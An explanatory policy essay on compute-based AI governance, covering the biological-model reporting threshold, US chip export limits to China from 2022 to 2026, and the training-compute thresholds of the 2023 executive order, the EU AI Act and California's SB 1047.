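President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. These models learn patterns from DNA, RNA or protein sequences, and researchers use them to predict what a sequence does or to propose new sequences. The order did not explain the basis for either number.

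A separate, lower limit made sense in principle because biological models are far smaller than the largest language models, and a single limit of 10^26 would have missed all of them. The order's figures were to apply only until the Commerce Department defined better ones.

But 10^23 operations already cost only about $70,000 at the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler used. About 530 of Nvidia's A100 chips could perform them in a week at their nominal speed. Unlike the general limit, the biological one therefore did little to exempt universities and start-ups.

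The usual estimate of training compute, in operations, is six times the number of model parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) times the number of units of training data. Here, a unit is a nucleotide or an amino acid, the building block of proteins. The table uses this estimate for every model except ESM3, whose developer published its own figure.

| Model | Developer and release | Operations | Multiple of the limit |
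|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM, 100 billion parameters | BioMap and Tsinghua University, July 2023 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| Evo 1, 7 billion | Arc Institute and partners, February 2024 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.13 |
| ESM3, 98 billion | EvolutionaryScale, June 2024 | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion | Arc Institute and partners, February 2025 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Evo 2, 40 billion | Arc Institute and partners, February 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |

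The Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM had used six times the limit three months before the order appeared. ESM3, another protein model, used 11 times the limit eight months after the order. The smaller version of Evo 2, a DNA model, is so close to the limit that whether it exceeds it depends on how the computation is counted. Its developers never had to settle this under the order, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a month before Evo 2's release.

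Whether a model passes the limit is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In August 2026, researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute published AI-designed genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, according to the Hindustan Times. Their preprint names Evo 1 and Evo 2 as the models, and Evo 1 had used about an eighth of the limit. The result suggests that the limit did not cleanly separate models that can contribute to designing a whole virus from those that cannot. It does not show that a model below 10^23 operations can help with a human pathogen, because these viruses have very small genomes and do not infect people. AlphaFold 2, which transformed the prediction of protein shapes, needed about 3 × 10^21 operations, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

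The word "primarily" left another gap. A model trained mostly on ordinary text, with a large minority of biological sequences, would have had to be reported only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. Such a model could have used up to about 80 times as much compute on biology as xTrimoPGLM did without being reported.

Raising and lowering the limit both have drawbacks. Raising it tenfold would have excluded xTrimoPGLM and left ESM3 just above it, without any evidence that models between the old and new limits were safe. Lowering it tenfold, to 10^22 operations, would have brought in projects that cost about $7,000. A single A100 can perform that many operations in a year at its nominal speed. The general compute limits are still somewhat above what ordinary equipment can do, but a biological limit lowered to keep pace with capability would already be within its reach.

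### Controlling data by type

The alternative is to control what a model learns from, which some developers do voluntarily. The Evo 2 team left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus out of its training data. EvolutionaryScale removed viral and toxin sequences from the training data for the small, downloadable version of ESM3.

In February 2026 a group of biosecurity researchers proposed in *Science* that governments turn this practice into a system. Their "Biosecurity Data Levels" run from 0 to 4 and are loosely modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would remain open. The strictest levels would apply to new experimental results that link changes in a dangerous pathogen to traits such as how easily it spreads. Vetted researchers would use those results in secure computing facilities.

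The argument for controlling data by type is that a small set of such results could matter more to a dangerous model than billions of harmless sequences. A size limit on compute or data misses the small set and covers the harmless billions. Controls by type would also leave most biologists alone, including those who train very large models on plants or soil bacteria. Cheaper chips would not weaken these controls, because a developer without the data could not make up for it by buying more computing power.

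Leaving pathogen data out of training may not prevent a model from making useful predictions about a pathogen it has never seen, because it may learn enough from related organisms. Nobody knows the limits of this. Much pathogen data is also already public, since health agencies share viral sequences to track outbreaks and design vaccines. A new rule could restrict future data but could not withdraw what people have downloaded. Leaving data out protects less when the model is open-weight, because someone who has the missing data can continue the training.

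Classification is also harder than counting nucleotides or people. Deciding whether an experiment reveals something dangerous about a virus takes expertise, and experts may disagree. DNA screening is moving towards the same kind of judgment. The change that Ram described, from screening sequences by their resemblance to listed organisms towards screening them by function, requires suppliers to know what a sequence does. Under NSTM-6, NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern for all suppliers, which spares each of them that work but makes the whole system depend on how quickly NIST updates the list.

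Falling costs would also affect controls by type. Experimental results on pathogens are scarce today largely because producing them takes skilled people, special laboratories and time. The Hindustan Times describes an early 2026 project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected an AI model to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds and cut the ingredient cost of producing a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and the protein was harmless. But if automation makes experiments with pathogens cheaper too, more groups will be able to produce the restricted data themselves, and a rule about who may download it will not restrict them.

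## Performance limits on AI chips, 2022–2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of fast AI chips to China to limit the models developers there can train, because advanced models could help design weapons and surveillance systems. The general limit on exported computers does not count low-precision arithmetic, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a separate entry for these chips.

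### October 2022: speed and connection

Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to reach 4,800. The rate at which it exchanged data with other chips also had to reach 600 gigabytes a second, not counting traffic with its own working memory, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

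The second condition covered the speed of a chip's links to other chips, which the computer limits of the 1990s had ignored. This speed matters because large training runs split the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 times 16 is 4,992. Its link to other chips runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS apparently set both limits to cover the A100.

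Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a chip maker could avoid it by keeping a chip below either one. Nvidia kept its chips' computing speed and slowed the connection between them. A month after the rule, it announced the A800, an A100 with a link of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made the same change to the newer H100, which is about three times as fast as the A100 at AI arithmetic, reducing its link from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 and calling the result the H800.

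A slower link leaves chips idle while data moves between them, but programmers can reduce the idle time. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. To work around the slower link, its engineers did a good deal of programming and reserved 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip for managing communication, which left less capacity for computation.

BIS refused to delay parts of the 2022 rule by six months because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile equipment. However, the gap in the connection limit gave them about a year to stockpile.

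### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection limit and introduced two new measures. The first is *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, so TPP is the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the bit length. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

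Companies had complained that there were several ways to calculate the old figure. Some chips can skip zeros in the data, and their makers advertise the resulting speed. The new rule bases TPP on the speed without skipping, which settled a dispute that could have changed a chip's rating by a factor of two.

The second measure is *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only areas with modern, three-dimensional transistors. It stops a maker from avoiding the rule by cutting a controlled chip into smaller ones that a buyer can put back together. Half an A100 would have a TPP of about 2,500, well below 4,800, but the rule would still cover it because its density would be the same as the whole chip's, about 6.

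| TPP | Performance density | Sale of a data-centre chip to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which reviews it for 25 days |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which reviews it for 25 days |
| Anything lower | | Free under this entry |

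Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The H20, Nvidia's replacement for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion, so its TPP is 2,368. It is as large as the H100, at 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9. The H20's TPP and density are both just low enough to avoid even the duty to notify.

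Two smaller chips that Nvidia designed for China also fell just below the limits in the table. The L20 had a density of about 3.1 against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 had a TPP of 1,544 against a limit of 1,600. Staying under the density limit is expensive, though, because it takes a lot of silicon. The H20 uses as much silicon as a full H100 and delivers 15% of its TPP.

### The H20 and memory bandwidth

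TPP measures arithmetic, which is mostly what training requires. When a finished model runs, *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, can matter more. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory.

The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Reading a model with 60 billion one-byte parameters once takes the H20 15 milliseconds and the H100 about 18. Each token also requires about two operations per parameter, which take the H20 0.4 milliseconds and the H100 0.06. The H20 is therefore faster for a single user, at up to 67 tokens a second compared with the H100's 56, even though it has only 15% of the H100's TPP.

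The advantage disappears when many people use the model at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them, while the arithmetic grows with each user. In this simplified example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300. A company serving millions of people would still prefer the H100, but the H20 was much more useful than one would expect from its TPP. It also kept the H100's full 900-gigabyte link, which the 2023 rule no longer restricted.

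Running models became more important soon after BIS set the limits. From late 2024, developers released "reasoning" models that write thousands of tokens before they answer, and training began to include long stretches in which a model generates text and learns from the results. Analysts estimate that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024.

By then, BIS had started to control high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory next to the processor in most AI chips (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). Its December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, made it harder for Chinese firms to build their own chips. The rule did not restrict the H20, because it did not cover memory already packaged with a processor.

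In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence, citing the chip's memory and connection speeds. Officials had not first changed the published limits, so Nvidia could no longer sell without a licence a chip it had designed to comply with every number in the rule. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. In July the company announced that the government had promised it licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of the H20 revenue. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it. H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million.

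### The H200 ceilings of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, which is nearly seven times that of the H20. Its memory bandwidth, 4,800 gigabytes a second, is higher than the H100's.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Chips above the 2023 limits still need a licence, but officials now review applications to export them to China and Macau case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X is just under both ceilings, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000. The ceilings correspond to the products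 the President had agreed to release, much as the 1999 computer limits were just above the expected ratings of Intel's next processors. The rule does not tie either ceiling to what a buyer could do with the chips.

Several other conditions are about quantity and trust:

- The exporter must show that the sale won't delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips meant for the United States.
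- Sales of a chip to China may not exceed 50% of what American customers have received, measured in total TPP since the chip first went on sale.
- The buyer must screen its customers, including those who use the chips remotely, and keep military users out.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment in the United States.

The 50% cap is a relative threshold, set against a chip's American sales. It closes the route that produced the A800 and the H20, because a chip designed only for China has no American sales and so has a cap of zero. According to its summary, the rule also applies only to chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026. An approved chip's cap rises only while Americans keep buying the chip, so the cap will level off as they move to newer models.

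Re-exports and exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must pass through the United States, where the government collects the 25% as a tariff.

Some members of Congress wanted firmer limits. The SAFE Chips Act, which two senators introduced in December 2025, would bar the Commerce Department from approving faster chips for 30 months. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block individual sales.

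Few H200s reached China at first, and the US government was not the only obstacle. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), published the day BIS released the rule, cited a remark by David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the chip. In July an American official told Congress that exports had been "minimal". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

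Shipments then grew, and in the quarter to 25 October 2026 Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China, according to a Reuters report in Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 or so were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into the mainland. The number of H200s sold is uncertain because the $2.4 billion covers the whole Hopper family of chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

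These figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips and 600,000 would cost $18 billion, so most of the Hong Kong stock cannot be in that quarter's sales. Under the 50% cap, licensed exports of 600,000 would require American customers to have received at least 1.2 million. Export officials treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there have already left American control, and only Beijing's decision keeps them from the mainland.

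On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise as saying that China had largely refused deliveries even before the halt. The halt came a week after the departure of Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the sales, and a day after BIS released a new rule.

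### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip could still rent time on one abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as demand for Nvidia's chips fell in China, it rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where new data centres sold computing to Chinese customers. Limits on chip speed could not prevent this, and BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

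The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, reverses that advice. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China and other listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the count covers a single data centre or several linked ones that share work. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the operator changes who uses them. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

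The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, where officials consider diversion to China likely, but it makes an exception for American companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule formally removes most of an unenforced 2025 rule that would have set worldwide chip quotas and controlled model weights.

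Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek reported that its V3 run used 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. At that rate, 750 chips could repeat the run in about five months. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing under the threshold to train a strong 2024 model but not a leading 2026 one. The company could also try to rent from several unlinked data centres.

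It is also unclear whether BIS has the power to restrict remote access to chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority from Congress. BIS now says that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, which suggests how much overseas computing Chinese companies had been renting. Kress replied that other customers were waiting for the same chips and that Nvidia's total revenue would not suffer.

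### A fixed limit and faster chips

The 4,800 threshold has not changed since October 2022, but chips have become faster. The table compares the threshold with Nvidia's leading data-centre chips, using Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | Introduced | TPP | 4,800 as a share of it | 21,000 as a share of it | Chips in 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 96% | 421% | 2,404 |
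| H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 30% | 133% | 758 |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 13% | 58% | 333 |
| Rubin | 2026 | about 140,000 | 3% | 15% | 86 |

From the A100 to Rubin, the top chip's TPP doubled about every 16 months. Officials raised the computer limit of 1996 to 2002 often enough that it doubled every 15 months on average. They left the chip limit unchanged for more than three years, so a buyer restricted to chips below it has fallen further behind each year. When the H20 arrived, an H100 had nearly seven times its TPP, and Rubin has about 59 times the H20's TPP.

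Whether that makes the limit too strict depends on its purpose. Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit suits that aim, because the lead widens without any new decision. The H200 decision returned to the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead. The chip is now two generations behind Rubin, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. BIS (2026) quotes Kessler defending the decision by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". If the 21,000 ceiling replaces 4,800 as the effective limit, the limit will have risen by a factor of 4.4 in 39 months, doubling every 18 months, which is only slightly slower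 than the chips' performance has grown.

However, the absolute danger of what a buyer can train may matter more than how far the buyer lags behind. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 can do at least as much today as in 2022, and usually more, because developers have learned to train with numbers that use fewer bits. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training doubles the operations a chip performs at the same TPP. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits. Better algorithms also increase what a buyer can train on a given chip. So although the limit falls further below the best chips every year, it allows buyers to train more capable models.

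Consumer graphics cards have meanwhile reached the limit. Nvidia's best card for video games had a TPP of about 2,270 in 2020. The RTX 4090 of October 2022, which cost $1,599, had about 5,280, and the RTX 5090 of 2025 has about 6,700. BIS foresaw this and exempted chips not meant for data centres, so that the limits would not "increasingly control" them. But the exemption covers only chips with a TPP below 4,800, so an RTX 4090 can go to China only after a notice to BIS and a 25-day review.

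Nvidia made slower versions of its gaming cards for China to stay under the limit. The RTX 4090 D has a TPP of about 4,700, or 89% of the RTX 4090's. The RTX 5090 D has a TPP of about 4,750, but this is only 71% of the RTX 5090's, because the RTX 5090 was faster than the RTX 4090 and the limit had not changed. The limit is not aimed at gamers, and these cards lack the fast links that large training runs need, which TPP does not measure. Gaming cards are still not harmless, because Chinese workshops have rebuilt RTX 4090s with new coolers to fit them into servers.

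So far only the most expensive card in each generation exceeds the limit. The performance of the next model down rose from about 3,100 to 3,600 between the last two generations, and at that pace it would exceed the limit in three more generations, or roughly six years. The computer limits of the 1990s applied to ordinary office processors much sooner.

### What China can make

When export officials argued about foreign availability in the 1990s, they focused mainly on other countries' exports. The relevant supplier is now China itself, above all Huawei. The figures below come from company announcements and, for the older Huawei chips, outside estimates.

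| Chip | Year | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | about 140,000 | 22 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2023 | about 5,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,500 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 or 4.0, by version |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | planned for late 2027 | 16,000 | 9.6 |

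On speed alone, foreign suppliers have offered chips above the 4,800 TPP limit since 2023. Huawei's 910C, which joins two processors in one package, has five times the TPP of Nvidia's H20. But Huawei doesn't plan to match the H200's TPP until the end of 2027, and the chip it introduced in 2026 has a lower TPP than its predecessor. Measured by TPP, the gap between Huawei and Nvidia is growing.

Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of its 910C chips and performs about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly 1.7 times as many as a rack of 72 Nvidia chips from the B200's generation, Blackwell. It also uses about four times as much electricity as the rack, which is tolerable in a country with plenty of power, provided there are enough chips.

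Huawei's weaker point is supply. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some analysts gave much higher figures because Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC through an intermediary before TSMC cut off the supply. In September 2025 the press reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. That plan was uncertain because Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced chip-making machines and the December 2024 restrictions made memory scarce.

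Even if Huawei met its target of making 600,000 910Cs, its main product, in a year, their combined TPP would be about 7.5 billion. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong have more, about 9.5 billion, though the H200 is an older American chip. Chinese supply is large enough to undercut the control for a developer who needs a few thousand chips, but probably not for the industry as a whole.

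### Did the limits hold back Chinese developers?

Some of the best evidence that the limits held back Chinese developers comes from the developers themselves. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than leading American models because it was trained with less computation. Tencent spent less on equipment in 2025 than it had planned and blamed the supply of AI chips. According to press reports, DeepSeek also tried and failed to train a new model on Huawei chips that year, then returned to Nvidia's for training.

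Such statements are convenient for companies that want to explain a lag or persuade Washington to relax the limits. The companies' actions are harder to discount. They rented computing in other countries, and some bought smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024. Few buyers would accept the extra cost and legal risk if Huawei could supply enough good chips at home.

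The same behaviour is evidence that the limits let capable chips through. Nvidia produced a compliant chip within months of each rule, and DeepSeek trained V3, which came close to the best American models of its time, on H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed. But this is stronger evidence against how BIS designed that rule than against limiting chips at all, because BIS would have stopped the sale of H800s if it had restricted speed alone from the start. DeepSeek's success also came partly from better algorithms, which chip limits cannot restrict, and the scarcity of chips may have encouraged its engineers to find them.

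The substitution argument is that restrictions gave Chinese chip makers a protected market. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Huang said in April 2026 that conceding China was "a disservice to our country". Six months earlier, he had said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had dropped from 95% to zero. A Chinese company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips has less reason to return to Nvidia's, and its orders pay for Huawei's next design.

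Events since August 2025 complicate that argument. Washington reopened the market twice, first for the H20 and then for the far better H200, and Beijing kept most of the chips out both times, although Chinese companies wanted them. China's drive for its own chip industry also began years before 2022. If Beijing is determined to replace American chips, selling more of them will not preserve Nvidia's market there. Huang's supporters can reply that the restrictions made Beijing so determined, since a supplier that has cut off its customers once may do so again. Nobody can observe what Beijing would have done without the 2022 rule.

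At present, though, Huawei's main limit is how many chips it can make. It would gain little from more protected demand while its factories cannot meet the demand it already has. The restrictions on chip-making machines and memory directly affect that output, and they do not depend on a TPP threshold that Nvidia can design chips to stay under.

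## The first training-compute thresholds and the dispute over them, 2023–2024

Chip limits restrict the machines a developer can buy. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI also set a threshold for the training run itself, requiring companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. In August 2024, the California legislature passed a bill that combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a cost threshold of $100 million, but the governor vetoed it.

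### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that no government explained why it chose 10^26 or 10^25 over another number. Proposals from 2023 give some idea of the reasoning, since several set the threshold relative to models already in use. The best known of these models was OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. In April 2023, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that companies report training runs above 10^27 operations, nearly 50 times GPT-4's total. His colleague Jeff Alstott suggested 10^26 later that year, about five times as much as GPT-4.

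*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also lists a proposed moratorium above 10^24, which would have ruled out another GPT-4, and a plan that might have prohibited development above 10^26. Others thought a company that reached 10^26 should only have to file a report.

According to the same article, press coverage from November 2023 suggests that European negotiators considered a threshold above 10^26 before they agreed on 10^25 in December. Hooker thinks the American order, which came out during those negotiations, probably influenced how the Europeans framed the question.

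Heim and Koessler explain the difference between the two thresholds by which models each covered in 2024, when the largest known training runs used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The American threshold was above every known model, so it would apply only to future models, whose abilities nobody could yet test. The European threshold also covered the leading models at the time. A regulator might prefer the lower threshold if it suspects that existing models are already dangerous, or does not want to rely on their developers' word that they are not.

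As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. One model on sale in the EU, Inflection-2, was officially reported above 10^25 FLOP, and estimates also put GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above that level. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, passed it that month too. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have covered more than 200 models, up from two in 2017.

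### What the order and the AI Act required

Companies above the American threshold had to tell the government about planned and ongoing training runs, who held the resulting models' parameters, and how they protected the runs and parameters from theft. They also had to share the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The order required companies to report, but did not itself make them run the tests or hold back a model that did badly (Federal Register, 2023). Heim and Koessler think it still put pressure on companies to test, since few would want to report that they had tested nothing.

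The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and total computing power, provided the machines were in one data centre with fast links between them. At full speed, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Building one would take about 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at their 16-bit speed, or half as many at their 8-bit speed, and the order did not specify which speed counted. A cluster a tenth as powerful would need about 116 days to perform the same number of operations. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

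The Commerce Department had not replaced either of these interim numbers when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The AI Act demands more of companies above its threshold. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The developer can try to show that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold using other criteria, such as its number of users.

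The Act applies the label of systemic risk to models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time. If so, the standard rises as models improve, while the 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it. If the threshold stayed fixed, the Act would presume systemic risk in more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced.

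### California's $100 million test

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with a threshold of 10^26 operations and no cost threshold. By the time it passed, the bill covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million to train. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the developer would estimate this cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. A company that owned its chips would have used a rental price it never paid. Fixing the price at the start would have let a developer know in advance whether the law applied, but a developer close to $100 million would have had a reason to pick a low average.

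From 2026, the $100 million threshold would have risen each year with California's consumer price index. From 2027, a state agency would have set the number of operations, but Inside Global Tech noted that it would have had no power over the dollar amount. Consumer prices mostly rise while the price of computing falls, so the inflation adjustment would have moved the dollar threshold further from the cost of the computing it applied to.

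Let N be the number of operations in a training run, c the price of one operation and D the dollar threshold. The bill covered a newly trained model only if both conditions held:

N > 10^26 and N × c > D

When a dollar buys 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, which is the dollar threshold D. Once computing is cheaper than that, any run that costs D also exceeds 10^26 operations, so the dollar threshold alone determines which runs the law covers. The smallest covered run is then D/c operations, where c is the cost per operation.

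When the bill passed, training a model just above its compute threshold may already have cost too little for the bill to cover it. At Heim and Koessler's rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, 10^26 operations cost $70 million. That estimate implies that each chip runs at about 72% of its nominal 16-bit speed. At 40%, which is closer to what large runs achieved at the time, the same training would cost $126 million and the bill would cover it.

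The table shows how both estimates would change over time if the computation a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years, a rate Heim and Koessler cite for AI chips, and consumer prices rose by 3% a year.

| Year | Dollar threshold | 10^26 operations, chips at 40% | Smallest run covered | 10^26 operations, Heim and Koessler's estimate | Smallest run covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $100 million | $126 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
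| 2026 | $103 million | $65 million | 1.6 × 10^26 | $36 million | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $109 million | $34 million | 3.2 × 10^26 | $19 million | 5.8 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | $116 million | $17 million | 6.6 × 10^26 | $10 million | 1.2 × 10^27 |

Even on the higher estimate, a run of 10^26 operations would have fallen outside the law's scope within nine months. The state agency could not have fixed this, because it could only have made the law narrower. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would have brought in no new models, since a model still had to cost more than $100 million to be covered.

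The bill had a separate test for *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on more data. This test covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Here the dollar amount was lower relative to the compute, so the number of operations would have stayed relevant for longer, until about 2026 on Heim and Koessler's estimate.

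The bill would still have covered the leading developers by a wide margin. The largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year, while the smallest run the bill covered would have grown by a factor of about 1.4.

### The veto

SB 1047 would have imposed heavy duties on developers of models above its threshold. Before training, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to pay for an outside audit every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

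Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security* reported that he also objected to the bill's strict standards for "even the most basic functions" when a large system performed them.

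If small models are dangerous, that is a reason to regulate them too rather than exempt large ones. The executive order had done this for biological models by setting a separate, much lower threshold. Newsom's second objection is stronger, because SB 1047 would have required an audit and a shutdown mechanism for any model above its size and cost thresholds, whatever tests of the model showed. Its ban on release, however, depended on the model's risk.

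### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter, with tests then used to decide which safeguards a model needs. They argue that any precautions the threshold itself triggers should be reversible. For example, a developer might have to guard a large model against theft from the start, but could relax its security if testing found little risk. American environmental officials similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they begin a full ecological risk assessment.

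On this view, most AI rules should have no compute threshold, because even a small hiring program can discriminate and a small model can infringe copyright.

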